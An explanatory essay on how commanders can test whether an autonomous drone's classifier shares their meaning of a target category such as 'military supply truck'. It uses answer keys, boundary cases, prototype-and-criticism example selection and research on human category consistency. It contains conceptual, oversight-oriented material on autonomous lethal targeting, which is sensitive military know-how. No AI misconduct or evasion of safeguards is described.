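# Testing an Autonomous System's Target and Object Categories with Examples, Boundary Cases and Counterfactual Previews Before Execution

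## What category mismatch is and why a readback misses it

A commander can task an uncrewed system, such as a drone or a robot boat, by naming a specific object or a category of objects. An order to strike the bridge at a given grid reference requires little classification, but if the order is to find and engage military supply trucks, the machine must distinguish them from everything else on the road. Tasking by category means the commander does not need to know where each truck is, but the outcome then depends on whether the machine classifies objects as the commander would.

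Take an invented case. A commander sends a group of drones into a valley with the order to find and engage military supply trucks. Enemy army lorries use the valley road. So do farmers on their way to market, a relief agency bringing in food, and local hauliers who will carry anything for anyone, the enemy army included. By "military supply truck" the commander means any lorry that is carrying ammunition, fuel or food to enemy units, whoever owns it. (Whether the law permits an attack on a hired one is a separate matter.)

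The *command category* is the set of things the commander means by the words of a command. The *system category* is the set of things the drones treat as falling under those words, which their sensors, software and thresholds determine. Any difference between the two is a *category mismatch*. If the drones include a farmer's old army lorry that the commander would leave out, the mismatch is an *over-inclusion*. If they leave out a white hired van full of shells that the commander would include, it is an *under-inclusion*.

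Three techniques might expose a mismatch before the drones act alone. An *exemplar query* is a request for the system to show vehicles it classifies as supply trucks. A *boundary case* is a vehicle chosen for being near the edge of one category or the other, such as a relief lorry in drab paint, which the system is asked to classify. A *counterfactual preview* shows how the system would classify a vehicle if one or more of its features changed, for instance if the same lorry lost its canvas cover. Each case that the commander and the system both classify is a *probe*. There appears to be no published trial of these techniques with commanders. The evidence for them comes from studies of classifiers, research on command between people, and accidents such as the 2003 shooting down of a British Tornado jet by an American Patriot missile battery.

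### How far plain-language tasking has come

American forces want to give orders of this kind in ordinary speech. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit offered up to $100 million for prototypes of an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for uncrewed vehicles of many makes (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). In the announcement, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then directed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a partner in the challenge, asked for plain language that states effects, constraints, timing and priorities, and for the human to keep a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why.

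Most of the sample orders are about movement. The Pentagon's example in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026) was "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", which leaves little to misclassify (a USV is an unmanned surface vessel). But the guidance quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* also has vehicles waiting for further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". "Threat" is a category, and a map doesn't show what belongs in it. The competition was due to move toward orders like this. It began with software alone, and the Los Angeles Times listed later stages for "target-related awareness and sharing" and then "launch to termination".

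The Department of War had advanced the programme by November and promised to publish the results when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reported live tests in which evaluators assessed whether an entry reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different vehicles. Neither account lists agreement between the operator's categories and the machine's as a criterion.

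Technology for turning speech into tasks is fairly mature. In *Team Players*, a trade-magazine survey, Strachan described a US Army dialogue interface for soldiers and robots, a commercial product called Anura that lets people task uncrewed systems by voice, and two university projects, Word2Wave and OceanChat, that convert instructions into mission plans for underwater vehicles. He also warned that large language models tend to fill gaps and make assumptions, which is a problem when they translate orders. There is much less public evidence that a machine can take a category from a spoken order and find the right targets. In a video of a Pentagon test in January, a narrator said the lead drone in a formation of four had identified what to hit. But Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets.

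### From a word to a target profile

Article 36, a British organisation that presses for public scrutiny of weapons, described the mechanism in an August 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes. Guns and ordinary bombs apply force to a "where and when", because a person decides where the target is and sends the shell or bomb there. Other weapons apply force to a "what". A person activates them within some period and area, a sensor collects data, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if the data match a stored pattern, called the *target profile*. Landmines have one, as do torpedoes that home on an acoustic signature.

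In the valley the process might run like this. A drone's camera records an image of a lorry. Software reduces the image to features, which an engineer may have chosen by hand (the number of axles, the height of the load bed, the heat of the engine) or which a neural network may have derived from labelled photographs, in which case many of them have no name in any human language. A classifier combines the features into a score, say between 0 and 1, that rises as the lorry comes to resemble the military trucks in the training photographs. The software then compares the score with a threshold. In symbols, the system category is

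S = { x : s(φ(x)) ≥ t }

where x is a vehicle as the drone meets it, φ(x) is the sensor data it gives off, s is the scoring function and t is the threshold. The words "military supply truck" appear nowhere in the formula. Somebody attached them to the output when building the system, and after that they do no work.

Article 36's plainest example is the landmine, whose sensor may be just a spring. An anti-personnel mine might go off under any weight above 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under any weight above 150. The designers of the anti-personnel mine intended it for enemy soldiers, but farmers, livestock and carts also fit its profile. Moyes concluded that a profile always approximates intent, and that the gap between them matters more the longer a weapon operates and the more varied the objects it encounters. A narrow profile will miss intended targets whose sensor data fall slightly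 outside it. A crude one will include things nobody meant to hit, so the commander has to rely on controlling where and when the weapon operates.

Testing can hide the gap as well as reveal it. Moyes imagined a weapon that homes in on the heat of any vehicle's engine. Its makers test it successfully on armoured vehicles and tell the commander that it targets armoured vehicles. The trial has shown that armoured vehicles fit the weapon's target profile, but not that buses and tractors fit it too. A commander would have the same problem with a supply-truck recogniser that had passed every test, all on photographs of army trucks. If the recogniser is machine-learned, the commander cannot list the likely confusions by thinking of lookalikes, because, as Moyes noted, the objects it mistakes for the target may not resemble the target in any way a person could perceive.

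An exception that has the drones engage trucks unless they detect a relief emblem is itself a profile with its own errors, as Article 36 found when it discussed proposals of this kind. A relief truck becomes a target again if mud hides its emblem, and an army truck is protected if it displays one. The exception also makes civilians responsible for marking themselves as civilians.

### Mismatch as the area between two boundaries

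The idea can be made precise with a diagram from *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022), which examines what people learn about a classifier from explanations of its outputs. Each point in the two-dimensional diagram is a possible input. A dashed line, the *task decision boundary*, separates inputs whose true label is positive from the rest. A solid line, the *model decision boundary*, separates inputs that the model labels positive from the rest. The model is wrong on inputs between the two lines and right on all others. Formally, if f(x) is the true label and g(x) is the model's label, the error z(x) is 1 where f(x) ≠ g(x) and 0 elsewhere.

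In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the dashed line f is the truth, and a separate function represents a person's own idea of the truth, which may be wrong. For orders, the commander's classification, given full knowledge of the vehicle, can replace f, because a word in an order has no true extension apart from what the commander meant by it. The area between the lines then becomes the category mismatch. A doctor's diagnosis can in principle be checked against a biopsy, but a commander may never have decided whether an empty army truck driving home is a "supply truck", in which case part of the dashed line does not yet exist.

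The diagram shows two kinds of mismatch. Over-inclusion is the region inside only the solid line, and under-inclusion is the region inside only the dashed line. The area of either region is a poor guide to harm unless we know how many vehicles on the actual road fall in it.

Suppose that 100 lorries pass through the valley in a day and that the commander would count 30 of them as military supply trucks. With the threshold at 0.7, the drones also count 30, which would reassure a commander who expected about that many. Yet only 22 lorries may be on both lists, so the drones would wrongly engage eight and wrongly let eight through. If the threshold is raised to 0.9, the drones count 18 lorries, of which 16 belong to the command category. Over-inclusions fall from eight to two, and under-inclusions rise from eight to 14. The total mismatch is 16 lorries at either setting, even though the drones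 would wrongly engage six fewer lorries at the higher one. No threshold removes both kinds of error as long as a farmer's old army lorry scores higher than a hired van full of shells.

### What a readback tests

In a readback, the receiver repeats an order to the person who gave it. Soldiers and pilots use readbacks to catch transmission errors. If the commander said "north road" and the radio operator heard "south road", the repetition differs from the order and one of them will probably notice. When the drones send back "find and engage military supply trucks", the commander learns that the words arrived but learns nothing about the set S, because a system that would strike every lorry with a canvas cover sends back the same sentence as one that would strike only army trucks.

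Asking for a paraphrase may be worse than asking for a word-for-word readback, even though it looks better. A language model could answer that it will engage vehicles which carry ammunition, fuel or food for the enemy's forces, and the commander would agree with every word. But a different component may sort the lorries. In one entry to the Pentagon's challenge, OpenAI's software sat between the operator and the machines. People familiar with the plan told the Los Angeles Times that it would only translate commands into digital instructions, with no part in running the swarm or in targeting authority. In a design like that, a good paraphrase is evidence about the translator but not about the recogniser on the drone, which had no part in producing it.

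Questioning the recogniser directly would not supply the missing information either. Suppose two white vans from the same haulier drive up the valley, one loaded with shells and the other with flour. If the camera records the same data from both, φ gives the same value for both, so their scores are equal and they fall on the same side of any threshold. The classifier does not represent the difference in cargo, which matters most to the commander. Article 36 argued that such a system makes no distinction between the intended and unintended things that match its profile, because that distinction exists only between human intent and the machine's performance. The classifier therefore contains no answer to a question such as "Do you leave out civilian hauliers?", although a language model attached to it may well produce one. To find the problem, someone who knows about the two vans has to test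 the system on both and see that it treats them alike.

Better orders would help a little. *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, cites a 2007 experiment by Winner and colleagues. Statements of intent that spelled out the commander's priorities gave people a better shared interpretation than statements that prescribed particular courses of action. Unlike a person, who can act on a priority after reading it, a drone can use the extra words only if something in its sensor data corresponds to them.

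### The four-battalion study

Armies have a stronger check than the readback, called a *backbrief*, in which the subordinate explains to the commander before execution how they will carry out the order. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer and behavioural scientist, ran a field experiment in the 1990s that shows how much even a backbrief can miss. Holder discussed the experiment when working out what a robot would need to follow a soldier's intent.

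Four active-duty battalions took part: two armour, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real training scenario, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write a battalion order, including a statement of intent. Each battalion's four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. The company commanders believed the exercise was practice in writing orders; only the battalion commanders and their operations officers knew it was about intent.

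An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their specific mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's goal. In the other, they had completed the mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to guide a response to both. The battalion commanders first said what they expected each company commander to do. The company commanders then responded to the same reports, and the battalion commanders judged those responses against their expectations.

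Sixteen company commanders with two reports each made 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of them, or 53 percent. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and arrived at the expected action by coincidence. In three more, the battalion commander accepted a response substantially different from their own because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, the count is 11 of 32, or 34 percent. The length of time the commanders had served together, from one week to 21 months, made no visible difference.

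Some of the failures occurred because battalion and company commanders disagreed about the meaning of doctrinal terms such as "delay", which the Army defines in its manuals and teaches in its schools. A company commander who repeated the order to delay the enemy would have passed any readback. These officers had done more than that by presenting whole plans, but their disagreement became apparent only when a situation arose that the plan had not covered.

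Other failures had nothing to do with vocabulary. Some company commanders proposed manoeuvres they had no time for, some would not act without more information, and some kept to their assigned mission after events had overtaken it. So the 15 failures on the lenient count, or 21 on the strict one, do not measure how often people disagree about a category. The study was also small, and the battalion commanders who had written the orders did the first round of judging. They judged people's tactical decisions, whereas a drone's recogniser sorts objects. One could argue that the machine is the easier case, because fear and tedium do not affect it, or the harder one, because it learned from photographs while the company commanders had the same professional training as their superiors. The percentages therefore do not show whether a drone would do better or worse. But for drones too, a sound account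 of the plan in shared vocabulary is weak evidence that two parties will treat an unforeseen case alike.

The three coincidences also matter for probing, because a system can give the commander's answer for a reason the commander would reject. For example, it might exclude a relief lorry because the lorry is painted white. Counting right answers will not reveal that the reason was wrong.

Shattuck turned the experiment into a training method. The battalion's executive officer spends about an afternoon inventing three to five situation reports in which the original mission is blocked or has succeeded early, but the commander's intent still holds. The commander reasons aloud on video about what each subordinate should do. The subordinates get the same reports and are recorded separately, reasoning aloud about what they would do. They all then watch the recordings together, and the executive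 officer looks for differences in the reasoning as well as in the chosen action. The four battalion commanders said they had learned a great deal from the original experiment. Shattuck expected the method to bring large improvements, but the experiment had no second round to test whether later orders fared any better.

The method is close to a set of probes if vehicles replace the situation reports and a recogniser replaces the subordinates. The order of the steps is worth keeping because the commander states a view before hearing anyone else's. Chen and colleagues' work on machine learning models gives a reason for this. They argued that explanations of a model can teach a person where its decision boundary lies, but cannot reveal where the model is wrong unless the person brings some knowledge of the task. In their experiments, which they offered as support rather than proof, participants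 agreed with the model's labels more often after the researchers removed the intuitions that might have led them to disagree.

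## Fixing the commander's own answers before questioning the system

Checking the drones' answers requires something to compare them with, so the commander starts without the system. The commander writes down what is in the command category, what is out and what is undecided. Lorries carrying ammunition, fuel or food to enemy units are in, relief vehicles are out, and empty army trucks driving home may be undecided. A staff officer then assembles the probes, each a photograph with a line or two of facts about the vehicle, and the commander classifies them one at a time. These recorded classifications are the *answer key*, which is *blind* if the commander completes it before seeing any of the system's output.

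One reason for working blind is that a commander who sees the system's answer first may simply accept it. If a photograph arrives labelled "supply truck, 0.83", the viewer may look for whatever makes the lorry a supply truck. No trial appears to have measured how strong this effect is on commanders, but answering blind is useful even if the effect is weak. With both sets of answers on file, software can list every disagreement and separate the over-inclusions from the under-inclusions. If the commander only scrolls through the system's answers and approves them, the record looks the same whether they agreed with an answer or overlooked an error. A commander who has written nothing down can also assume, without noticing, that the system's category matches their own.

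### What existing orders already settle

The commander starts with some decisions already made. Under the US Army's *Army Targeting* (2023), the field manual for choosing and attacking targets, the commander approves a list of *high-payoff targets*, meaning targets whose loss to the enemy would contribute significantly to the success of the commander's own plan. The commander also approves *target selection standards*, which staff officers use to judge whether a report of a target is timely and accurate enough to pass on. A two-hour-old report of a truck near a crossroads whose location is only roughly known may fail these standards even if the truck is certainly a supply truck, because the standards filter reports and do not define "supply truck".

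Rules of engagement, which limit when and against what a force may use its weapons, remove more cases, as do no-strike lists. In a reservation to the 2016 edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9*, since replaced, Germany described the no-strike list as the entities that the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, designates as protected. Attacking a listed entity may break the law or only breach alliance policy, depending on why the Council listed it. The key should give the reason beside each exclusion, because a higher authority can relax a policy but not a legal protection. A list also works best for things with a fixed address. Even if a relief agency is listed, a drone still has to recognise that a lorry belongs to it.

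Some of the hardest cases remain open because the allies disagree about them. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), a *dual-use* entity serves both a military and a civilian function, and may or may not be a valid military objective. Germany objected that a dual-use entity is always a valid military objective, by definition. A lorry carrying relief flour stacked on top of ammunition would count as a military objective on Germany's reading, but would need a further test on the doctrine's.

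There is a similar split over doubt. Under the NATO text, a commander who cannot tell whether a normally civilian object is helping the enemy's forces should presume that it isn't. The United States recorded a reservation that customary international law contains no such presumption. If the presumption applies, the drones should leave alone a hired lorry that the commander has marked undecided; otherwise, somebody has to write down a default.

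The US Army advises commanders to settle the criteria for engaging sensitive targets in as much detail as possible before combat begins. Its examples of sensitive targets include enemy leaders, weapons of mass destruction facilities, and targets in areas with a high risk of collateral damage, which would include a target on a valley road full of farmers.

### What a photograph leaves out

An article in Eunomia Journal distinguishes a target's physical characteristics (such as shape, size and appearance) from its functional ones (what it does for the enemy) and its cognitive ones (how it thinks and makes decisions). A camera can record a lorry's shape, markings and movement, but not who owns it, what its load is for or whether its crew intend to surrender.

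Doctrine relies heavily on features that cannot be seen. In its reservations to the NATO text, the United States defined a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the threat. NATO's examples of protected buildings that the enemy has turned to military use are a church used only to store weapons and an empty hospital that houses a command post. From the air, both might look much as they did before the war. NATO requires intelligence about how the enemy is using such a building before anyone engages it.

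Probing with images therefore cannot confirm a category that depends on ownership, use or intention. If the commander and the system both classify a photograph of a white van as "out", they agree only about white vans in photographs. The haulier's vans look identical, so the system has to classify them all the same way, whatever they carry. If 20 of them use the road in a week and two carry shells, leaving them all out produces two under-inclusions, and counting them all in produces 18 over-inclusions. No threshold and no further training on the same kind of image can reduce the errors below two. A different sensor might, for example by detecting that a heavily loaded van sits lower on its springs, although a heavy load of flour would have the same effect.

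This is why each probe in the key needs its line of facts. The commander can answer from the photograph, then read the facts and answer again. If the two answers differ, the category depends on something the camera missed. The drones will then need either another source for that information or a narrower order that doesn't require it.

### How steady a person's categories are

The key treats the commander's answers as fixed, but there is reason to doubt that they are. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, such as vehicles, then asked them again in a second session. The students agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers on clear cases (a chair is furniture, a cucumber is not), but on items of middling typicality, such as bookends as furniture, they disagreed with one another and frequently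 reversed themselves. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* puts the reversal rate for borderline items at up to 22 percent, and other accounts put it as high as 30.

People can also answer consistently and still disagree with each other. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people in the United States and assigned each of them one animal or one politician. Someone assigned "finch" saw 36 pairs of other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose the one more similar to a finch. Each pair appeared twice. People repeated their own answer 88 percent of the time, but agreement between people averaged only 50 percent. Over most of the range of actual agreement, they expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions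 such as whether a finch is smart. They repeated their own answers 86 percent of the time and again fell into several groups with measurably different concepts.

The 50 percent figure is hard to interpret because, with only two possible answers, people would agree about half the time by chance. Marti and colleagues also reported values as low as 33 percent for some words, which a simple count of agreeing pairs could hardly produce. People who disagree about similarity may also still agree about what belongs in a category. For example, two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin may still pick out the same finches at a bird table. The overconfidence seems more likely to carry over to a commander, who will probably overestimate how fully the staff share the commander's meaning of "supply truck" and so see no need to ask.

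Neither study tested officers giving orders, who have professional training and, in this procedure, a written list in front of them. The training and the list might make their answers more consistent. But the officers in the four-battalion experiment disagreed about "delay" even though the Army had defined the term.

Some disagreements with the system will thus be the commander's own inconsistency. Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012), in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, used a formula that helps to estimate how many. If a person says "in" to an item with probability p each time, and the two occasions are independent, the chance of the same answer twice is

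p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose the commander would reverse 20 percent of their answers on borderline vehicles. Setting the expression equal to 0.8 gives p ≈ 0.89, or 0.11 for a vehicle that the commander usually leaves out, so any single answer differs from the commander's usual one about 11 percent of the time. With 20 such vehicles in the key, a system that always gave the commander's usual answer would still disagree with the key about twice. Engineers who changed the system to match the key in those two cases would make it worse at predicting the commander's usual answers.

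### Second raters, repeated items and "undecided"

The most direct remedy is to repeat items. The software asks some of the borderline probes again later, in a new order, and flags any that the commander answers differently. Commanders may appear more consistent than they are because they remember their earlier answers. The laboratory studies of category membership left a week or more between sessions, whereas a commander may have only an hour. In one of Hampton and colleagues' experiments, 13 of 32 students admitted trying to recall their earlier answers, although this made no significant difference to their consistency. Each repeat also takes time that could be spent on a new probe.

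A second officer can fill in a separate answer key without taking any of the commander's time. McCloskey and Glucksberg found that individuals tend to waver on the items people disagree about, so a different answer from the second officer is a warning that the commander's may change. The staff should not vote on the answer, because the order is the commander's and a majority can be wrong about what the commander meant. But a second officer who consistently means something else by "supply truck" has still revealed a problem worth fixing, since other subordinates may read the order the same way.

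There is little evidence that allowing the answer "undecided" makes category judgments more consistent. Hampton and colleagues had 32 students judge 150 statements twice, a week apart. Half the students could answer only true or false, and the rest could also say that they were not 100 percent sure. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers measured how consistently students answered "true" as opposed to anything else, and did the same for "false". The extra option raised consistency from 82 to 90 percent on general knowledge but made no difference on category membership, where consistency was 82 percent without it and 81 percent with it. In a larger experiment on categories alone, 62 students judged 132 items two weeks apart, and consistency was 83.2 percent without a "maybe" option and 83.6 percent with one.

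Hampton and colleagues had predicted this from a threshold model, in which a person judges whether an item is similar enough to the category to pass a cut-off. Adding "unsure" replaces one unstable cut-off with two, because deciding what is *clearly* a fruit is as hard to do consistently as deciding what is a fruit. Students who first answered "unsure" to a category statement repeated that answer only about half the time, compared with 80 percent on general knowledge.

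"Undecided" still belongs in the key, but a commander who uses it freely should not conclude that the remaining answers are firm. Recording the kind of doubt behind each "undecided" would help. "I don't know what it is carrying" is doubt about the facts, which people seem to report fairly reliably and which intelligence may resolve. "I don't know whether an empty one counts" is doubt about the order, and the commander has to resolve it with a written ruling, because they may answer the same question differently next week. For a commander short of time, the second officer is probably the most useful check for the time it takes, but only repeated items measure the commander's own consistency.

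### A short key for the supply trucks

The commander in the valley might produce the following key, answering from each photograph before reading the facts.

| Vehicle | From the photograph | Knowing the facts | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army lorry with markings, taking shells to an enemy battery | In | In | Load and destination, which its appearance happens to match |
| Hired civilian lorry, taking shells to the same battery | Out | In | Load and destination |
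| The same hired lorry, taking flour to market | Out | Out | Load and destination |
| Relief lorry in military paint, taking food to a village | In | Out | Who runs it and who receives the food |
| Farmer's old army lorry, full of vegetables | In | Out | Owner and load |
| Army lorry with shells aboard, whose crew have radioed their surrender | In | Out | A message the camera cannot pick up |
| Empty army lorry driving home | In | Undecided (order) | Whether "carrying" covers a truck that will carry again tomorrow |
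| Covered lorry leaving an enemy depot, load unknown | Undecided | Undecided (facts) | Intelligence about the load |

Once the commander knows the facts, they have a firm answer for six of the eight vehicles. A system that matched the answers the commander gave from photographs on all six would look perfect in a test that used only photographs. It would be right about only two, the marked army lorry and the hired lorry carrying flour, when judged by the answers based on the facts. It would miss the hired lorry carrying shells and wrongly engage the relief lorry, the farmer and the crew who had surrendered. The cases were chosen to be awkward, so two in six is not an estimate of how often the system would be right in ordinary traffic.

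The entry "in" beside the hired lorry carrying shells records only that the commander means the category to include it. The legal adviser may still forbid the attack, and the answer key should then give that exclusion and its reason on the same line.

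## Asking the system for examples of a category

Once the answer key is on file, the staff can ask the drones for examples of a military supply truck. They choose a pool of images for the recogniser to search and a rule for picking a few of them. The selected images appear on a screen, with the commander's classification of each beside the system's. The examples have to come from the recogniser the drones will use in flight, not from a language model attached to it.

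The examples could come from the photographs used to train the recogniser. It was trained to reproduce the labels on these pictures, so it will probably get nearly all of them right. The photographs are more useful as evidence of what the engineers had in mind. If the folder labelled "supply truck" holds only army lorries, the system is likely to leave out hired ones.

A library of images from earlier operations can include notes on each vehicle's owner and load, and the commander can classify the images days ahead. But the vehicles may come from another country or season. Yesterday's drone footage of the valley shows the traffic that the drones will meet, although often nobody knows what the vehicles were carrying. A staff with a few hours could search the footage first, then use the library for cases where the load matters.

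The query can also spoil the blind comparison. If the screen shows only lorries that the system accepted, the commander knows the system's answer before giving their own. The staff can avoid this by mixing in rejected lorries and hiding the system's labels until the commander has answered.

### Which lorries to show

On the invented day with 100 lorries on the road, the drones accepted 30 at a threshold of 0.7, and the commander would have left out eight of them. Eighteen of the 30 scored 0.9 or more, including only two of those eight. The example also assumes that the screen has room for twelve lorries.

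The easiest rule to program is to show the highest-scoring lorries. Twelve lorries picked this way include at most two of the eight over-inclusions and may include none. A random draw of twelve from the 30 would include 3.2 over-inclusions on average. It is also the fairest guide to how often the system is wrong about the lorries it accepts, though twelve is a small sample. The twelve lowest-scoring accepted lorries would include six over-inclusions, but a commander who saw only those would greatly overestimate how often the system is wrong about the rest.

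Another rule is to show typical cases, meaning lorries that resemble many of the others the system accepted. These give a quick and fairly accurate idea of what the system mostly engages, but are unlikely to reveal a small, odd group, such as three relief lorries among 30 vehicles.

None of these rules can reveal an under-inclusion, where the system leaves out a lorry that the commander would count. Every accepted lorry is in the system's category by definition, so it can only reveal the opposite error. The eight lorries that the drones wrongly let through are among the 70 rejected ones, so a commander could look at all 30 accepted lorries without seeing any of the eight.

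The staff therefore also need to see some of the lorries the recogniser rejected. Those that scored just below the threshold are a reasonable start. But a hired lorry full of shells may score 0.08, below dozens of vans delivering bread, and a search just under 0.7 will miss it. To find such lorries, the staff have to start from the commander's category, by running the vehicles marked "in" in the answer key through the recogniser and seeing which it rejects.

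### Prototypes and criticisms

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) offered a more systematic way to pick examples. They argued that typical cases, which they called prototypes, are rarely enough to convey a complex set of data, and that people also need *criticisms*, cases that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, finds both using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of data differ. Jitkrittum (2017) set out the formulas in journal-club slides with the same title.

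Let x₁ to xₙ be the images in the pool, here the lorries that the system accepted. A function k(x, y) measures how similar two images are. It might equal 1 for identical images and fall towards 0 as they differ more. For a set P of prototypes, the method calculates

J(P) = (2 / n|P|) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1 / |P|²) Σⱼ Σₗ k(xⱼ, xₗ)

where i runs over the whole pool, and j and l run over the prototypes. The first term is high when the prototypes resemble many images in the pool. The second is high when they resemble one another, and subtracting it stops the method from filling the screen with near-identical army lorries. The software starts with no prototypes and keeps adding whichever image raises J the most. Under certain conditions on k, this shortcut achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible score.

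To find criticisms, the method calculates for each remaining image

f(x) = (1 / n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1 / |P|) Σⱼ k(x, xⱼ)

which is the image's average similarity to the pool minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A large positive value means that the pool has many images like this one and the prototypes have too few. A large negative value means that the prototypes have too many. The method picks images for which f is large in either direction, with a bonus for sets of criticisms that differ from one another.

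Suppose the 30 accepted lorries were 22 identical army lorries and eight identical relief lorries, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them. If the staff asked for one prototype, the method would choose an army lorry. For a relief lorry, f would then be 8/30 − 0, or about +0.27, and for another army lorry it would be 22/30 − 1, or about −0.27. The method uses the absolute value of f, so the two would score equally as criticisms. If the staff asked for two criticisms, the bonus for variety would produce one of each. A commander looking for surprises wants only the relief lorry, so it would make sense to keep only positive values of f for an exemplar query. Finding examples among the rejected lorries would require a second run, because the method draws criticisms from the same pool as prototypes.

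Kim and colleagues tested the idea in a pilot study with four men, the results of which appear in Jitkrittum's slides. Each man answered 21 questions, the first three for practice. For each question, he saw six groups of one kind of animal, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and chose which group a new image belonged to. The men were right 87.5 percent of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75 percent with prototypes alone, 55 percent with a random sample of the same size and 56 percent with 100 images of each group. They answered fastest with prototypes alone, taking 1.04 minutes per question, compared with 1.37 with criticisms added and 1.86 with all the images.

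Four people are too few to establish that criticisms help, as Jitkrittum implied in remarking on the number of subjects. The standard deviations ranged from 20 to 41 percentage points, much more than the 12.5 points between the top two conditions. The men were also learning which animals belonged together, not looking for a classifier's mistakes. The case for including criticisms in an exemplar query therefore rests mostly on the logic of the method, which is sound as long as k distinguishes a relief lorry from an army lorry.

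### Twelve lorries

Suppose the staff fill the screen with four typical accepted lorries, four accepted lorries unlike the typical ones, three near misses and one rejected vehicle from the answer key. They have pieced together the facts about each vehicle from informants and checkpoints. The commander sees the twelve in shuffled order, without scores, and reads the facts about each before giving an answer.

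| Reason for showing it | Vehicle | System's score | Commander's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, accepted | Four marked army lorries taking shells to the front | 0.94 to 0.98 | In | Four agreements |
| Poorly represented, accepted | Army fuel tanker | 0.83 | In | Agreement |
| Poorly represented, accepted | Covered army lorry carrying wounded soldiers | 0.88 | Out | Over-inclusion |
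| Poorly represented, accepted | Farmer's old army lorry, full of vegetables | 0.81 | Out | Over-inclusion |
| Poorly represented, accepted | Relief lorry in drab paint | 0.76 | Out | Over-inclusion |
| Near miss, rejected | Army lorry without its cover, carrying rations | 0.66 | In | Under-inclusion |
| Near miss, rejected | Builder's lorry with a canvas cover, carrying cement to a village | 0.64 | Out | Agreement |
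| Near miss, rejected | Cattle lorry | 0.61 | Out | Agreement |
| Marked "in" in the key, rejected | Hired civilian lorry taking shells to an enemy battery | 0.08 | In | Under-inclusion |

The display revealed three objects that the system wrongly included in the category and two that it wrongly left out. The four typical lorries took up a third of the screen and revealed no errors, but they were worth including. If the commander had rejected them, that would have shown that the system was wrong about most of what it engages.

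Like the answer key, most of these findings depend on facts that the photographs don't show. Judging from the photographs alone, the commander would have disagreed with the system only about the uncovered ration lorry.

The display does not measure how often the drones will be wrong. Three of the eight accepted lorries on the screen are over-inclusions, compared with eight in 30 on the road. The rate on the screen should be higher, because the staff chose half of the accepted lorries shown there for being unusual.

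### Systems that find every instance of a named thing

Until recently, an exemplar query for a new category would usually have required training a new classifier. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every matching object in an image. It takes about 30 milliseconds to process an image with more than 100 objects on one high-end processor. At that speed it could search a thousand frames of valley footage in half a minute, so the main limit would be the commander's attention rather than computing time.

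Carion and colleagues checked their training data in two steps that resemble the two halves of an exemplar query. In one, reviewers accepted or rejected each outline that the software had drawn for a phrase. In the other, they searched the whole image for instances it had missed. The team also trained AI models to do both checks. On new kinds of imagery, the model for checking outlines worked well without further training, but the model for finding missed instances needed some human labels from the new setting, so omissions seem to be harder to check for in unfamiliar settings.

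Carion and colleagues also measured how far the model and people disagree. Their main score combines how well the model's outlines match a human annotator's with how reliably it reports whether the object is in the image. SAM 3 scored 54.1, against an estimated 72.8 for people. The annotators also disagreed with one another, in one example about whether a vehicle was a "Jeep". Where three annotators had labelled the same image for the same phrase, the two who agreed best scored 76.2 against each other, while a random pair scored 55.5.

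SAM 3 scored 54.1 when compared with whichever of the three annotators it matched best, and people scored 72.8 on the same terms. The figure of 55.5 for agreement between people comes from a stricter comparison, so it does not show that the model differs from people no more than they differ from each other. Part of the gap between SAM 3 and people comes from sloppy outlines, which would matter little to a commander who only wants to know which lorries the category includes. When scored only on whether the object was present, SAM 3 reached 0.82 and people 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement.

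These figures come mostly from everyday photographs. Words work much less well on images taken from above, such as a drone's. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (Dabaja and Celik, 2026) tested SAM 3 on satellite and aerial images without further training. On a benchmark of 20 kinds of object, the class name alone produced an average precision of 11.67 out of 100, a score that rewards finding the objects, locating them accurately and raising few false alarms. That still beat all four rival families of models tested. When the researchers marked one true instance in the image, the score rose to 67.35. Some of the increase is artificial, because the marked object counted towards the score and the researchers could mark one only in images that contained the class.

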